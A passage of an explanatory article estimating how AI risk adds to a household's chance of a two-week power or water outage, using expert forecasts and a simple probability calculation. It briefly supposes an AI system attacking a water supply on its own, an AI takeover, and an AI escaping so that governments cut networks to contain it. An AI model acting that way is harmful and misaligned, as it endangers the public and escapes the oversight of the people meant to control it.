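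Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that rapid self-improvement would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040. Spread evenly over the roughly two years before 2029, his 20 per cent is about 10 per cent a year, a third of Shlegeris's figure for the coming year. Erdil and Shlegeris both follow the evidence closely, and neither seems to be making an obvious mistake. A family has no good way to settle their disagreement and should probably take both estimates seriously.

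### What a forecast of AI capability leaves out

The family doesn't need to settle it to decide how much water to store. These forecasts are mainly about when AI will reach some level of ability, and Mowshowitz points out that this is a separate question from when that ability will affect the physical world. Before a new ability can cut off anyone's water, somebody has to use it against a water company, or an AI system has to do so by itself. The attack then has to get past the staff, stop the supply, and keep it stopped while engineers try to work around the damage.

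Much of the danger in the shortest forecasts is also from AI takeover, and supplies would be little help against that. Supplies are most useful while AI is strong enough to help criminals or hostile states cause disruptions but humans still run repairs and relief. This doesn't require superintelligence. The models in the UK test already existed in December 2026, and somebody who shares Erdil's timeline could reasonably expect serious outages in 2027.

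More capable AI could also shorten outages by finding faults and writing fixes. But the NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the near term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. Governments could also cause an outage if they disconnected networks to contain an AI system that had escaped. It is hard to guess how long they would leave the networks off, and none of the forecasts above includes an estimate.

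### The chance for one household

Weather provides a starting point. Over the ten years from 2016 to 2025, perhaps five million Americans lost power or running water for two weeks or more. About 3.3 million of them were in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017, and most of the others were on the mainland after storms such as Helene. In a population of roughly 335 million, the yearly chance is about

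5 / (10 × 335) = 0.15 per cent.

Without Puerto Rico, the figure is closer to 0.05 per cent. These figures are rough and overstate the need for supplies, because help usually arrives within two weeks. Asheville, for example, was handing out bottled water within days, although its tap water was unsafe for much longer.

AI then adds to this risk. The added chance that a household will face a two-week outage is

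*q* × *f* × *l*,

where *q* is the chance of a major AI-related failure of power, water or food supplies somewhere in the country, *f* is the share of households it reaches, and *l* is the chance that it lasts two weeks. Suppose that *q* is 20 per cent, *f* is 5 per cent and *l* is 20 per cent. The added chance is

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.2 per cent.

Nobody has measured any of these inputs. With a 20 per cent chance of a national emergency, a mainland household has about a 0.25 per cent chance of a two-week outage, including outages caused by weather. That is just above the 0.2 per cent at which we earlier estimated that a fourteenth day of supplies is worth storing. If *q* were 5 per cent instead, the total would be about 0.1 per cent, and the fourteenth day would not be worth storing.

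The first few days of supplies are much easier to justify. If every such failure lasted at least three days, the same inputs would give a 1 per cent chance of needing three days of supplies, before counting storms. Even with *q* at 5 per cent, the chance would be 0.25 per cent.

Where a family lives can matter more than any of this. Most people in Puerto Rico went through one outage of more than two weeks in those ten years, a rate of about 10 per cent a year. A family there has good reason to keep two weeks of food and water even if it isn't worried about AI.
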